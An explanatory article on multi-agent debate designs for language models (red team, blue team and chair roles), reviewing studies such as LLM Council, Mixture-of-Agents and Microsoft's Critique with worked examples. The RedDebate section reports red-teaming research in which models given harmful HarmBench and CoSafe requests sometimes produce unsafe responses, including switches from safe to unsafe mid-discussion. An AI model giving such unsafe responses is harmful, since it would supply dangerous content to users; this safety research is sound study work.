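# Red-Team, Blue-Team and Chairperson Designs for Deliberation Among AI Models

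## What are red-team, blue-team and chairperson designs?

Red-team, blue-team and chairperson designs give several AI language models different jobs in answering the same question. In the red-team and blue-team design, the blue team proposes an answer and defends or repairs it, while the red team looks for faults in it. In the chairperson design, several models answer separately, and another model, the chair, reads their answers and writes the final one. The two designs are easy to combine. *The Confident Liar* (2026), a study of debate between models, uses a Constructor that commits to an answer, an Auditor that criticises it and a Synthesizer that reads the exchange and writes the result. These roles correspond to a blue team, a red team and a chair.

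A puzzle makes the difference concrete. Someone writes a positive integer on each of the six faces of a cube, labels every corner with the product of the three faces that meet there, and finds that the corner labels add up to 1001. What do the six faces add up to? Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, put this question to three copies of ChatGPT, which answered 18, 1001 and 31. The right answer is 31. (Each corner touches one face from each of the three opposite pairs, so the corner labels add up to the product of the three pair sums. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the pair sums must be 7, 11 and 13.)

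Suppose the copy that answered 18 is the blue team. A red-team model receives the puzzle and the blue team's working, with an instruction to find what is wrong. It might object that no three pair sums can add up to 18 and also multiply to 1001, and the blue team would then have to redo its solution. The two models reach 31 only if one of them works it out. A chair has an easier start because it receives all three answers, 18, 1001 and 31, with their reasoning. But two of the three are wrong, and the chair has to recognise which argument holds. Du and colleagues used neither arrangement. Their copies read one another's solutions and answered again, and all three then gave 31.

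### The basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. That text is called the prompt, and it contains the question and any instructions. The base model is the trained model itself, such as a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, regardless of the role a prompt gives it. A persona is a character, expertise or viewpoint that comes only from instructions. For example, telling a model to answer as a sceptical cardiologist gives it a persona but does not change the base model.

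The models that work on one question together form a panel. A mixed panel uses different base models, and a uniform panel uses only one. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (September 2026) includes both kinds. Its uniform panel has three members, all running on GPT-5.6 Terra and each with its own history, and its most varied panel uses models from three developers. A round is one pass in which the members write, usually after reading what the others wrote in the previous round. At the end, a judge may pick a winner from the members' answers, or a chair may write a new text from them, called a synthesis.

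A designer can set persona, role and base model independently. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies describing 151 multi-agent debate systems and coded each setting separately. Distinct personas appeared in 53.6 per cent of the systems, but only 27.8 per cent mixed base models, so most of the variety in this research has come from instructions. A judge took part in 38.4 per cent of the systems. The closest match to a chair is an "editor" that composes or refines the final response. Editors took part in 3.3 per cent of systems, though judges and summarizers sometimes do part of an editor's work.

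### Where the roles come from

The colours come from war games. In American exercises during the Cold War, the blue team played the friendly side and the red team played the enemy, because communist flags were red. Pentagon officials rehearsed the Vietnam War this way in the 1960s. Computer security later adopted the terms. A red team breaks into an organisation's network with the organisation's consent and reports how it got in, while a blue team defends the network. More loosely, a red team is any group whose employer tells it to take seriously possibilities that everyone else thinks are far-fetched, to guard against groupthink.

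The red team resembles an older role, the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed to argue against a candidate for sainthood. Both roles make dissent a duty, so that criticism does not depend on someone having a doubt and being willing to voice it. Psychologists have tested in human groups whether assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent. The chairperson role comes from committees, where one member listens to the others and reports a conclusion on behalf of all.

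The analogy to human red teams is weakest when the models are most similar. A human red team usually brings its own experience and information, but two copies of one base model have learned from the same text, and instructing one to disagree gives neither any new knowledge.

### Votes, personas and the other kind of red-teaming

Several familiar techniques resemble these designs but work differently. The simplest is sample-and-vote, also called self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. The model gives each answer without seeing the others, and no model criticises any of them. On the cube puzzle, a vote over 18, 1001 and 31 would have been a three-way tie. Voting also needs answers that a program can count, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters much better than reports or advice.

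Discussion can still end in a vote. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 exchange answers and explanations for up to three rounds, each with a statement of its confidence. The system then chose the answer

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i} f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{a}_i = a)$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence of member $i$, the function $f$ corrects that confidence, and the last term is 1 if member $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 if it did not. In words, the system adds up the corrected confidence behind each answer and takes the largest total. One member with a weight of 0.8 therefore beats two members who agree on something else with 0.3 each. ReConcile is a mixed panel with real discussion, but it has no chair, and it cannot return an answer that no member gave.

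One model can also play several characters within a single reply. Duke University's *using an ai council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026) describes an "AI council" as a structured prompt or workflow whose roles include a skeptic, a citation checker, an equity and accessibility reviewer and a final synthesizer. When all of this happens in one prompt, one base model writes every part in one pass, so the skeptic's criticism is a continuation of the text it is supposed to criticize. In a uniform panel, each member can answer before seeing the others' answers. But the members still share biases and gaps in knowledge because they are copies of one model, which Chen and colleagues attribute to identical training data and architecture. A red team that runs on the blue team's base model therefore fills the red-team role but may be poorly equipped for it.

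In AI safety, red-teaming usually means attacking a model to expose harmful behaviour, for instance by writing prompts that might draw out instructions for a weapon, so that its developer can repair the weaknesses. The red team in a deliberation panel attacks a particular answer to a question, raising objections that the blue team or the chair can use before the user sees anything. The same system may do both, as when a panel debates whether a request is an attempt to get round a model's safeguards, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

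### From the debate papers to commercial products

The machine versions date from 2023. Du and colleagues gave the approach its research name, multi-agent debate. Their version had no fixed roles. Every copy of the model answers, reads the other answers and revises its own. With three copies and two rounds, the method raised accuracy on short arithmetic problems from 69.0 per cent under majority voting to 81.8 per cent. The gain on school mathematics was smaller, from 81.0 to 85.0 per cent, with error margins of nearly four points on either side, so it is weak evidence of an improvement.

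*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, also from 2023, addressed a weakness of self-correction. Once a model has settled on an answer, asking it to reflect tends to produce the same answer again, even if it is wrong. The paper set an affirmative side against a negative side prompted to disagree, with a judge to decide when the debate may stop. On 200 arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0 per cent alone, 29.5 per cent with sample-and-vote and 37.0 per cent with the debate. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0 per cent, so using a better base model raised the score more than adding the debate did. All the models in these comparisons have long since been replaced, so the figures are better evidence of why the idea caught on than of what it would gain today.

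Mixed panels, which combine different models, were at first a side interest. According to Chen and colleagues, Du and colleagues tried ChatGPT with Bard on only 20 questions. ReConcile made mixed panels its main subject in September 2023. Research grew quickly after that. Of the studies in Motger and colleagues' survey, 14 appeared in 2023, 57 in 2024 and 70 in 2025, although the search ended that July. Motger and colleagues count a system as debate only if the models can oppose one another over several rounds, and they exclude one-way feedback. By that standard, a chairperson design whose members never reply to each other is not a debate, though writers on the subject use the names loosely.

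The chair became popular through LLM Council, a hobby project that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in November 2025. Models from several companies answer a question and rank one another's answers, then a "Chairman" writes the final response (Language Log, *LLM Council*, 2025). *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) adapted Karpathy's code for three councils of four models each, and *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) divided the chair's job between an analyst and a writer.

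Companies followed within months. In February 2026 the search company Perplexity introduced Model Council, which sends a query to three models and has a synthesiser arrange the results in a table, according to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*. On 30 March Microsoft added two features, Critique and Council, to Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot assistant. In Critique, one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it. In Council, two models each write a full report. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the announcement, gives the two features different uses, and this difference affects what later experiments can show.

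### Two purposes

Critique is meant to give the user one improved report. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* explains that a GPT model generates the report and Claude gives it a second pass. Council shows the user where the models disagree, by keeping both reports and adding a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each alone contributes. Microsoft's announcement credits that summary to a "judge model", which reads both reports as a chair would but leaves the user to decide between them.

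These purposes call for different evidence. To find out whether a panel improves answers, evaluators compare its final text with a known solution or a marking scheme. Microsoft did this for Critique on 100 research tasks and reported a score 7.0 points above the best system in the benchmark's original paper. Compared with Researcher's own single-model version, Critique gained 3.33 points in breadth and depth of analysis and 2.58 in factual accuracy. Microsoft was testing its own product, with an OpenAI model as the grader, so these results are weaker evidence than an independent test would provide. The announcement has no score for Council. Microsoft could have graded each of Council's two reports on the same benchmark, but those grades would not show whether a reader who saw both reports made a better decision than a reader who saw one.

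Some research pursues the second purpose. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) had several models score each neuroscience paper independently, partly because a single output holds little information about disagreement, while a council makes disagreement measurable. Duke University's guide also emphasizes this purpose. It recommends a council for reducing a person's attachment to the first answer and making uncertainty visible, and rejects the idea that a council can force the truth out of a model. Other studies pursue neither purpose. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* has an optional chairman but excludes the chairman's output from its analysis because it studies how the members' own positions change. Its results concern the exchange between models and don't show whether the final answer improved.

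The two purposes can also conflict. A chair that confidently answered "31" to the cube puzzle would have been correct, but it would have hidden that two of the three members got it wrong. A reader who saw 18, 1001 and 31 side by side would have no better answer than before, but would know not to trust any of them without checking. However, a comparison table can only reveal errors on which the models differ. If every member makes the same mistake, the table shows agreement, which gives the reader more reason to believe something false.

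## How does a red-team versus blue-team exchange work?

A red-team versus blue-team exchange is a review with a right of reply. The red team criticises particular statements in the blue team's answer, and the blue team has to respond to each criticism before the answer goes out. Many systems leave out some of the steps. A full exchange runs like this:

1. The blue team writes an answer and gives its reasoning and sources.
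2. The red team returns a list of faults. Each entry quotes the claim it attacks, gives a reason, rates the severity and names a test that would settle the matter, such as a calculation or a figure to look up.
3. The blue team replies to every entry. It can concede the fault and withdraw the claim, rebut the fault with evidence, or repair the claim by rewriting it.
4. The red team reads the replies and marks each fault as closed or upheld.
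5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for the upheld faults until a stopping rule applies. For example, the exchange may stop when no serious fault is open, when a round brings nothing new, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.
6. A judge or a chair reads the draft, the faults and the replies, and rules on whatever is still in dispute.

The quotation in step 2 keeps the red team from making unanswerable complaints, such as "the report lacks nuance". It also lets a simple program check that the blue team wrote the words being criticized. The severity rating matters because a model told to find faults will usually find some, and a minor fault, such as a misplaced comma, should not delay an answer as long as a serious one, such as a wrong dose.

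*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) contains a working example of step 2, in which a model checks solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The checker goes through a solution step by step and reports faults without correcting them. It must classify each fault as either a critical error, which breaks the chain of the proof, or a justification gap, where the argument for a step is incomplete. After a critical error, it skips every later step that depends on the mistake, so the report doesn't list faults that only follow from that error. It still checks independent parts, such as another case of the same proof.

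### A worked example

Suppose a user asks what a new heart drug does. The blue team answers, "The drug halves deaths in people with heart disease," and cites a one-year trial (invented for this example) with 10,000 patients in each group. The red team points out three faults.

The first concerns "halves deaths". The red team objects that the phrase hides how rare death was to begin with, rates the fault as serious, and proposes to look up the death rate in each group. The trial report gives 2 per cent without the drug and 1 per cent with it. The blue team's phrase is true, since the relative reduction is one half, but a patient deciding whether to take the drug needs the absolute reduction:

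$$\frac{0.02 - 0.01}{0.02} = 50\% \qquad\qquad 0.02 - 0.01 = 0.01 = \frac{1}{100}$$

The blue team repairs the claim by restating it as one death avoided per 100 patients treated over a year. "Halves deaths" would also have been true if the risk had fallen from 20 per cent to 10, but the drug would then have avoided ten deaths per 100 patients.

The second fault is that the difference might be due to chance. The test is to count the deaths, and the blue team rebuts the objection by showing that there were 200 in one group and 100 in the other. With groups that large, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.7 to 1.3 deaths avoided per 100 patients, so the red team closes this fault.

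The third fault is that the draft makes a claim about "people with heart disease", but the trial included nobody over 75. The blue team answers that the drug probably works in older patients too, but offers no evidence. The red team maintains its objection, so a judge has to rule. If the judge sides with the red team, the final answer is that among heart patients aged 75 or under, the drug cut deaths over one year from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100.

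### What the red team sees, and what it must supply

The red team could raise the first fault because it had the trial report. If it had seen only the sentence "the drug halves deaths", it would have had to find the trial itself or let the statement pass because it was true. This is the main reason to show the red team the blue team's sources.

The case for showing the red team the blue team's reasoning is weaker. A red team that can read each step can point to the one that fails. But a model that reads a fluent argument before forming its own view may accept the argument's wrong conclusion. A designer can get some of both advantages by having the red team answer the question first and then read the blue team's reasoning, which requires one more model call.

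Designers also disagree about whether the red team must offer a rival answer. The Olympiad checker is not allowed to offer one, and its instructions describe it as a verifier, not a solver. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, the negative side must give its own answer and reasons. A rival answer helps most when the question has one short solution, because it gives the judge an alternative to choose. In the cube puzzle, someone still has to find 31 after an objection refutes 18. The requirement does more harm in reports and advice. In the drug example, "halves" is correct, so a red team required to propose a rival figure would have had to invent one. The judge may also reject a valid objection because the same model attached a bad alternative to it.

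### Who must prove the point, and for how long

Neither team in the drug example has evidence about patients over 75, so the outcome for the third fault depends on which team bears the burden of proof. If the blue team bears it, the answer keeps only claims that the team can support and loses some true statements. If the red team bears it, the answer keeps more claims, including more errors. A designer could sensibly assign the burden by severity, so that the blue team has to prove a claim about a dose while the red team has to prove a complaint about emphasis.

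Some systems don't specify which side has the burden of proof, which leaves the judge to decide. In *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025* (Saraç, Mergen and Kutlu, 2025), models debated whether tweets contain scientific claims. One tweet linked to a Bloomberg article about a lawsuit over Harvard admissions. The proponent argued that such a lawsuit rests on social science, so the tweet implied a scientific claim. The opponent replied that an indirect implication was not enough. The judge had instructions to decide from the transcript and the tweet, but none on which side should win a draw. It ruled that the tweet contained no explicit scientific claim, which in effect put the burden of proof on the proponent.

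Some evidence favours using few rounds. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* capped its debates at three rounds and let the judge stop them earlier, and most needed only one. When the researchers instead fixed the length of debates about translations, quality was highest after the first round, but still lower than when the judge chose when to stop. Longer exchanges also give the blue team more chances to give in to incorrect criticism.

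*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to continue a discussion after all the models have responded safely. The system puts harmful requests to three models, which discuss one another's responses, and it stores lessons from any unsafe response in a memory for later use. Three rounds worked best among lengths of up to five. Stopping as soon as all three models had responded safely avoided generating 1,686 of 3,600 responses. But some models that began safely gave unsafe responses later in the discussion, and early stopping kept those failures out of the memory. When Asad and colleagues rebuilt the memory without them, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 16.0 to 17.8 per cent. Continuing after the models agree is therefore useful in a system built to find weaknesses, but much less so in one that only has to answer a user's question.

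### Two assigned sides and a judge

The best-known early format, from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, replaces the list of faults with speeches. The affirmative side speaks first, and the negative side has to disagree with the answer it has just read. Both sides also receive a reminder that they need not fully agree, because the aim is to find the correct answer. After each round the judge reads the whole debate so far, $H$, and makes a yes-or-no decision:

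$$J_d(H) = \begin{cases} \text{True} & \text{if the debate has produced the solution} \\ \text{False} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A verdict of "True" ends the debate. If the rounds run out first, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript, written as $J_e(H) = a$. Neither side has to resolve any particular objection, so a good point that the other side ignores affects the outcome only if the judge notices it.

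One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about how many times a circle turns when it rolls, without slipping, once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The affirmative side divided the large circumference by the small one and answered 3. The negative side objected that the small circle also makes one turn by travelling around the large one, and gave the correct answer, 4. (The centre of the small circle, with radius $r$, travels along a circle of radius $4r$. That path is $8\pi r$ long, and $8\pi r / 2\pi r = 4$.) A single model that reviewed its own work accepted 3.

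This puzzle suits the format unusually well because the obvious answer is wrong. The Chinese sentences in the paper's translation test also suit it, because reading them literally is misleading. When all three roles ran on GPT-4, the judge chose the negative side 124 times and the affirmative side 67 times, with nine ties, and the paper attributes part of the improvement to this tendency. On questions where the first answer is usually right, a negative side with the same instructions would mostly attack correct answers.

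The debate also changed the wording of the translations more than it improved them. The paper measured how much a later candidate translation differed in wording from the first (0 means identical). The score was 19.3 for self-review and 49.7 for debate. The share of translations with an ambiguity error fell only from 29.0 per cent to 24.8, a reduction of about one-seventh. Telling the sides to disagree on every point did not give the best results either, which raises the problem of models objecting only because their role requires it.

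With GPT-4 as the judge, a GPT-4 debater beat a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater 136 to 52 when arguing the negative side and 120 to 77 when arguing the affirmative. The judge may have favoured its own base model, as the paper concludes, but GPT-3.5-Turbo is also a weaker model, and an impartial judge might have produced similar counts.

### Teams that confer before they speak

Saraç and colleagues put several models on each team. The members of each team discuss strategy in private, then make their opening arguments. Both teams confer again before every round of rebuttals. A judge then reads the public arguments, but not the private discussions, and decides whether a tweet belongs in the category under debate.

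Teammates could use private discussion to catch a weak argument before the other side hears it, but the prompts tell them to build on each other's views, find the strongest arguments and avoid repetition. The prompts don't tell them to check whether their side is right. In a debate about whether the Harvard tweet refers to a scientific study, one proponent suggested that the Bloomberg page might link to research on admissions bias. Its teammate agreed, saying that lawsuits of this kind typically cite such research. Neither could point to a study in the tweet, so the discussion had only added a second supporter for a guess.

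Models with assigned stances also cannot concede. In the two-model debate over whether the same tweet made a scientific claim, the proponent admitted in its second rebuttal that there was no explicit evidence, but kept arguing for an implicit claim through its closing statement. Under the six-step protocol, a blue team could have withdrawn the claim at the second rebuttal.

Saraç and colleagues scored their methods by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a method misses tweets it should flag or flags tweets it should not. They averaged the scores over three categories on 137 development tweets. Two different teams of three small models scored 0.8423, and two identical teams of five scored 0.8312. One-against-one debates between small models scored 0.8145 and 0.7923, and the best of these models working alone scored 0.7389. So conferring in teams may have helped. But a debate between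 two larger commercial models, o4-mini and Claude-4, reached 0.8545, and a council of five small models with a chair reached 0.8634.

The differences between the debates are too small to support firm conclusions. Two of the categories had only 26 positive tweets each and the third had 34, so a few tweets could account for the gap between the team debates and the better of the small one-against-one debates. The teams also made many more calls to models, and in the better team arrangement Llama 3.1 was both the judge and a member of one of the teams. Saraç and colleagues entered only the council in the official competition, where its F1 for scientific claims fell from 0.8756 on the development tweets to 0.7273 on the 240 test tweets. The team debate has no test score, and its development score may also be too high.

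### Devil and angel roles

A model that receives only criticism may abandon a good answer. Asad and colleagues tried to balance the criticism by adding two roles. After a debater responds to a request, a "devil" rejects the response and an "angel" defends it, whether or not the response is safe. The debater then reconsiders.

The study compared this arrangement with four others on two sets of harmful requests. Those in HarmBench ask for harmful content directly, while those in CoSafe do so indirectly through a dialogue. The study used two trios of models, one of small models from Mistral, Meta and Microsoft, and one of somewhat larger models (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1). A separate safety classifier, LlamaGuard, labelled every response, and the table gives the percentage labelled unsafe.

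| Arrangement | HarmBench, first trio | HarmBench, second trio | CoSafe, first trio | CoSafe, second trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no discussion | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Each model revises alone | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Discussion among equals | 28.8 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Devil and angel | 24.9 | 36.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Discussion with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

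Compared with a discussion without roles, the devil and angel roles reduced unsafe responses for the first trio but not for the second, whose unsafe response rate on HarmBench was 1.7 percentage points higher with the roles. The percentages for the discussions count responses from every round, not just the final answers.

The roles themselves may explain why the benefit is unreliable. If the devil objects to everything and the angel approves of everything, the debater can't use their verdicts to tell whether a response is unsafe. Only the content of their arguments can help, and small models may not be able to judge it. For the first trio on HarmBench, the devil-and-angel format also caused more switches from safe to unsafe responses than either of the other discussion formats, even though the overall rate was lower than in a discussion among equals.

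The questioner did best in all four columns. It takes no side and asks the debaters for evidence, examples or clarification, which is close to the "test that would settle it" in step 2. But the questioner ran on GPT-4o-mini, while the devil and angel ran on the small models themselves, so a better base model may explain part of its lead. Asad and colleagues report that a weaker, open-source questioner also improved results, so the base model probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

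### Review without a right of reply

Microsoft's Critique, the review feature in Researcher, limits the exchange to one draft and one revision. GPT plans the research, gathers sources and writes a report, and Claude then writes the improved version that the user receives. According to gauravanand, the reviewer checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report fully answers the request, and whether the draft supports every key claim with a precise citation to a reliable source.

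The announcement says the reviewer should not become a second author, but Claude produces the final text, and the announcement describes no step in which GPT can answer Claude's changes. Leaving out a reply saves a round when the reviewer is right, but any mistake the reviewer makes goes straight to the user. For example, if the reviewer deleted "one death avoided per 100 patients" because the citation looked weak, the model that had found the figure in the trial report would have no chance to restore it.

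Critique, in which the review goes unanswered, costs only about 20 per cent more than a single model, while Council, which produces two full reports, costs roughly 2.5 times as much, according to Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026). The reviewer can work from an existing draft and its sources, which probably explains most of the difference. Microsoft runs Critique by default when a customer has enabled Anthropic's models.

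Microsoft tested Critique on the benchmark from *DRACO* (2026), whose tasks come from anonymised requests to Perplexity's research product. It ran each of the 100 tasks five times, and GPT-5.2 graded the reports against task-specific marking schemes covering factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citation quality. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft also reports the lead as 13.88 per cent, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50.

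That lead comes from comparing two companies' whole products, including their search tools and prompts, so it can't all be attributed to the review step. The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* points out that the comparison also left out OpenAI's newer Deep Research, built on GPT-5. Comparing Researcher with its own single-model version is a fairer measure of the review, and those gains were smaller. The largest was 3.33 points, for breadth and depth, followed by 3.04 for presentation. Microsoft reports that the gains were statistically significant in all four dimensions. They were also significant in eight of the ten subject areas. The exceptions were academic questions and "needle in a haystack" questions, where results varied widely.

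Microsoft says the second pass is meant to strengthen "structure and completeness", and the gains fit that purpose. They are weaker evidence that one model catches another's factual mistakes, because accuracy rose less than breadth or presentation.

Microsoft's announcement also doesn't report a test in which one GPT model reviews another GPT model's draft on the same 100 tasks. Critique differs from the single-model version by adding a second pass and by giving that pass to a different company's model. Without the GPT-only test, the effects of these two changes can't be separated, and a second pass by the same model family might have produced much of the gain. According to GeekWire, Microsoft expects eventually to have Claude draft and GPT review as well, but that wouldn't separate the effects either, because the reviewer would still come from a different family.

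## How does a chairperson model synthesise the answers?

A chair starts from several finished answers, unlike the reviewer in Microsoft's Critique, which works on one draft. How it uses them depends on whether it is told to give a verdict, write a new text or compare the answers, and on what else it receives, such as the members' opinions of one another's work. Andrej Karpathy's LLM Council is the easiest system to examine because its few hundred lines of code are public, so anyone can check which text goes to which model.

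### The three stages of LLM Council

The default panel has four members: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro is also the chair.

In the first stage, the program sends the user's question to all four members at once. Each member receives only the question, without a role, a persona or any mention of a panel. If a model fails to reply, the program continues with the others.

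In the second stage, the program replaces the models' names with labels such as "Response A" and "Response B", then puts the question and all the answers into one prompt. Each member writes what every response does well and badly, then ranks the responses from best to worst in a fixed format that the program can read. VentureBeat reports that the criteria are accuracy and insight, but the prompt in the code includes neither, so each member applies its own standard.

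In the third stage, the chair receives the question, the four answers and the full text of the four reviews. Its instructions are to combine these into a single accurate and comprehensive answer, taking into account the rankings and any patterns of agreement or disagreement. The instructions include no rule for handling contradictions between answers. A complete run takes nine model calls: four for the answers, four for the reviews and one for the synthesis.

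The program also restores the models' names in the third stage. It labels the answers with names such as GPT-5.1, but the reviews still refer to "Response A" and "Response B", and the prompt has no key matching letters to names. The answers appear in the same order as the letters, so the chair can infer that the first is Response A. If it matched them wrongly, it would credit one answer with praise that the reviewers gave to another.

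Published accounts disagree about whether a model also ranks its own answer. VentureBeat reports that each model receives the other models' responses. A review of the project by the software company VirtusLab says that each model also judges its own response, and the code confirms this. The program sends every member the same ranking prompt, which contains every answer. The call includes no conversation history from the first stage, so a member could recognise its own answer only by its style or content.

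Karpathy found that the models were often willing to rank another model's response above their own, though this was his impression from reading book chapters with the tool, not a count. Some later versions still guard against models favouring their own answers. The software package *Multi-LLM council system with peer review and synthesis* leaves out a model's vote for itself by default. Another package, *Multi-model LLM deliberation with anonymized peer review*, has each model rank only the other responses, and it shuffles them first. Shuffling addresses a separate weakness in Karpathy's version, where all the members read the answers in the same order, so any tendency to favour the first answer would push all four rankings in the same direction.

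### How the program averages the ranks

After the second stage the program calculates each answer's average place:

$$\bar{r}_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i} r_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the rank reviewer $i$ gave answer $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of reviewers who ranked that answer. A lower average is better. Suppose four reviewers rank four answers as follows.

| Answer | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Reviewer 4 | Average |
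|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

A and B each rank first on two of the four lists. B leads only because Reviewer 4 put A last. If Reviewer 4 had put A second, both answers would have averaged 1.5. Averaging therefore penalises an answer that one reviewer thinks is bad, even if the others like it. This is desirable if Reviewer 4 has found a mistake that the others missed, but not if Reviewer 4 has misread the answer. The average is the same in both cases, so the chairperson can tell them apart only by reading the written review.

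Leaving out self-votes may help little, because reviewers can still rank a rival's answer last. Suppose Reviewer 1 wrote A and Reviewer 4 wrote B. Without the authors' votes for their own work, A's places are 1, 2 and 4, averaging 2.33, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, averaging 1.67. B's lead grows from 0.5 to 0.67 because Reviewer 4's last-place vote for A still counts.

The averages can also be wrong because the program misreads a ranking. If a reviewer omits the heading that introduces its final ranking, the program uses the order in which the review mentions the responses. A reviewer that discussed A, B, C and D in turn would then appear to have ranked A first and D last. As a safeguard, the interface shows the extracted ranking below the text of each review, according to *CLAUDE.md*, a file of technical notes on the project.

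LLM Council shows the averages to the user but leaves them out of the chair's prompt, which contains the members' reviews. The chair doesn't have to follow the members' ranking, so it can base its synthesis on D, the answer with the worst average.

*Language Model Council* (2024) had earlier produced such a ranking as its main result. In that project, 20 models wrote test questions together, answered them and evaluated one another's answers, because a single model acting as judge may be biased. The questions tested emotional intelligence by asking for open-ended responses to conflicts between people. Such questions have no answer key, and the opinion of a large group is a reasonable substitute. On factual questions, however, a panel can rank a wrong answer first.

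Even on matters of taste, a panel's ranking may differ from the user's. Karpathy's models consistently rated GPT-5.1 the most insightful and ranked Claude last, but he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. VentureBeat suggests that the models may share a bias towards long or confident answers. One reader's preference is weak evidence of such a bias, but the average rank does reflect only the models' judgements.

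### Choose, merge or map

A chair can choose one of the answers (if this is all it does, it is a judge), merge several into a new text, or map where they agree and disagree and leave the decision to the user.

Suppose a user asks whether a 2,000-watt heater and a 3,000-watt kettle can run together on an extension lead rated at 13 amps, on a 230-volt supply. The first member answers no, because the appliances need 5,000 watts and the lead can carry only about 3,000 (13 × 230 = 2,990). The second also answers no but gives no figures, and adds that the user should always unwind the lead from its reel because a coiled lead can overheat. The third answers yes, because a kettle boils in a few minutes.

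| Job | What the user receives | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | The first member's answer, word for word | The advice to unwind the lead, and the fact that one member said yes |
| Merge | "No. The appliances need 5,000 watts and the lead carries about 3,000. Run them one at a time, and unwind the lead fully." | The fact that one member said yes, and the source of each point |
| Map | "Two members say no because of the load. One says yes because the kettle runs briefly. One adds a warning about coiled leads." | A definite answer |

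Choosing one member's answer is the most conservative job. Every word comes from a member, so the chair can't introduce a mistake of its own, but it also can't add the second member's warning to the first member's calculation. Merging can produce an answer that is better than any member's, or it can produce a bad compromise. For example, "avoid running them together for long, but a quick boil is fine" sounds balanced, but following it would overload the lead.

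Mapping shows the user the disagreement but leaves them to settle it. A user who can add up the loads will see at once that the third member is wrong, but others may read "two against one" as odds of two to one, even though a count of models is not a probability.

LLM Council's chair merges the models' answers into one. The program keeps the original answers and reviews in tabs beside the synthesis, so users can compare them by hand.

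### Mixture-of-Agents and its layers of chairs

The best-known evidence that merging can beat choosing is older than LLM Council. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, built a system that merges answers repeatedly. Several models answer a request separately. In the next layer, each model reads the request and all the first answers, and writes its own synthesis. Another layer can do the same with the syntheses, and at the end a single model writes the final text. In symbols, the input to the next layer is

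$$x_{i+1} = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n}\left[A_{i,j}(x_i)\right] + x_1$$

where $x_1$ is the user's request and $A_{i,j}(x_i)$ is the text that model $j$ in layer $i$ writes after reading $x_i$. The symbol $\oplus$ means placing the $n$ texts in a prompt that asks for a synthesis, and the plus sign means attaching the original request.

The standard version used six open models in each of the first two layers and one model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, in the third, for a total of 13 calls. Each model in the second layer acts as a chair, and the last model acts as a chair that combines their six syntheses. It reads the request and the syntheses, but none of the first answers. If all six syntheses left out an important warning from one of the first answers, the final chair could not recover it from the texts it was given.

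The synthesis prompt is stricter than Karpathy's. It warns the model that some responses may be biased or incorrect, and asks it to evaluate them critically and improve on them rather than copy them. It doesn't ask the model to report disagreements, so the final text can omit conflicts between answers, as in LLM Council.

Wang and colleagues tested the system mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests. An evaluator based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from GPT-4, and the score is the win rate, corrected for length. The standard version scored 65.1 per cent, against 57.5 for GPT-4o, the strongest single model in the comparison, and 43.9 for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat alone. Qwen did clearly worse when it had to select one of the proposed answers than when it wrote a new one from them.

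This result supports merging for open-ended requests, where a response can gain from one member's example and another's caveat. It is less informative about questions like the cube puzzle in the first section, because a text that combines 18, 1001 and 31 is no better than 31 alone. The score also depends on the preferences of a GPT-4 evaluator, which may not always favour the correct answer. On a second benchmark, the system's answers were more correct and factual than Qwen's own, but slightly more verbose.

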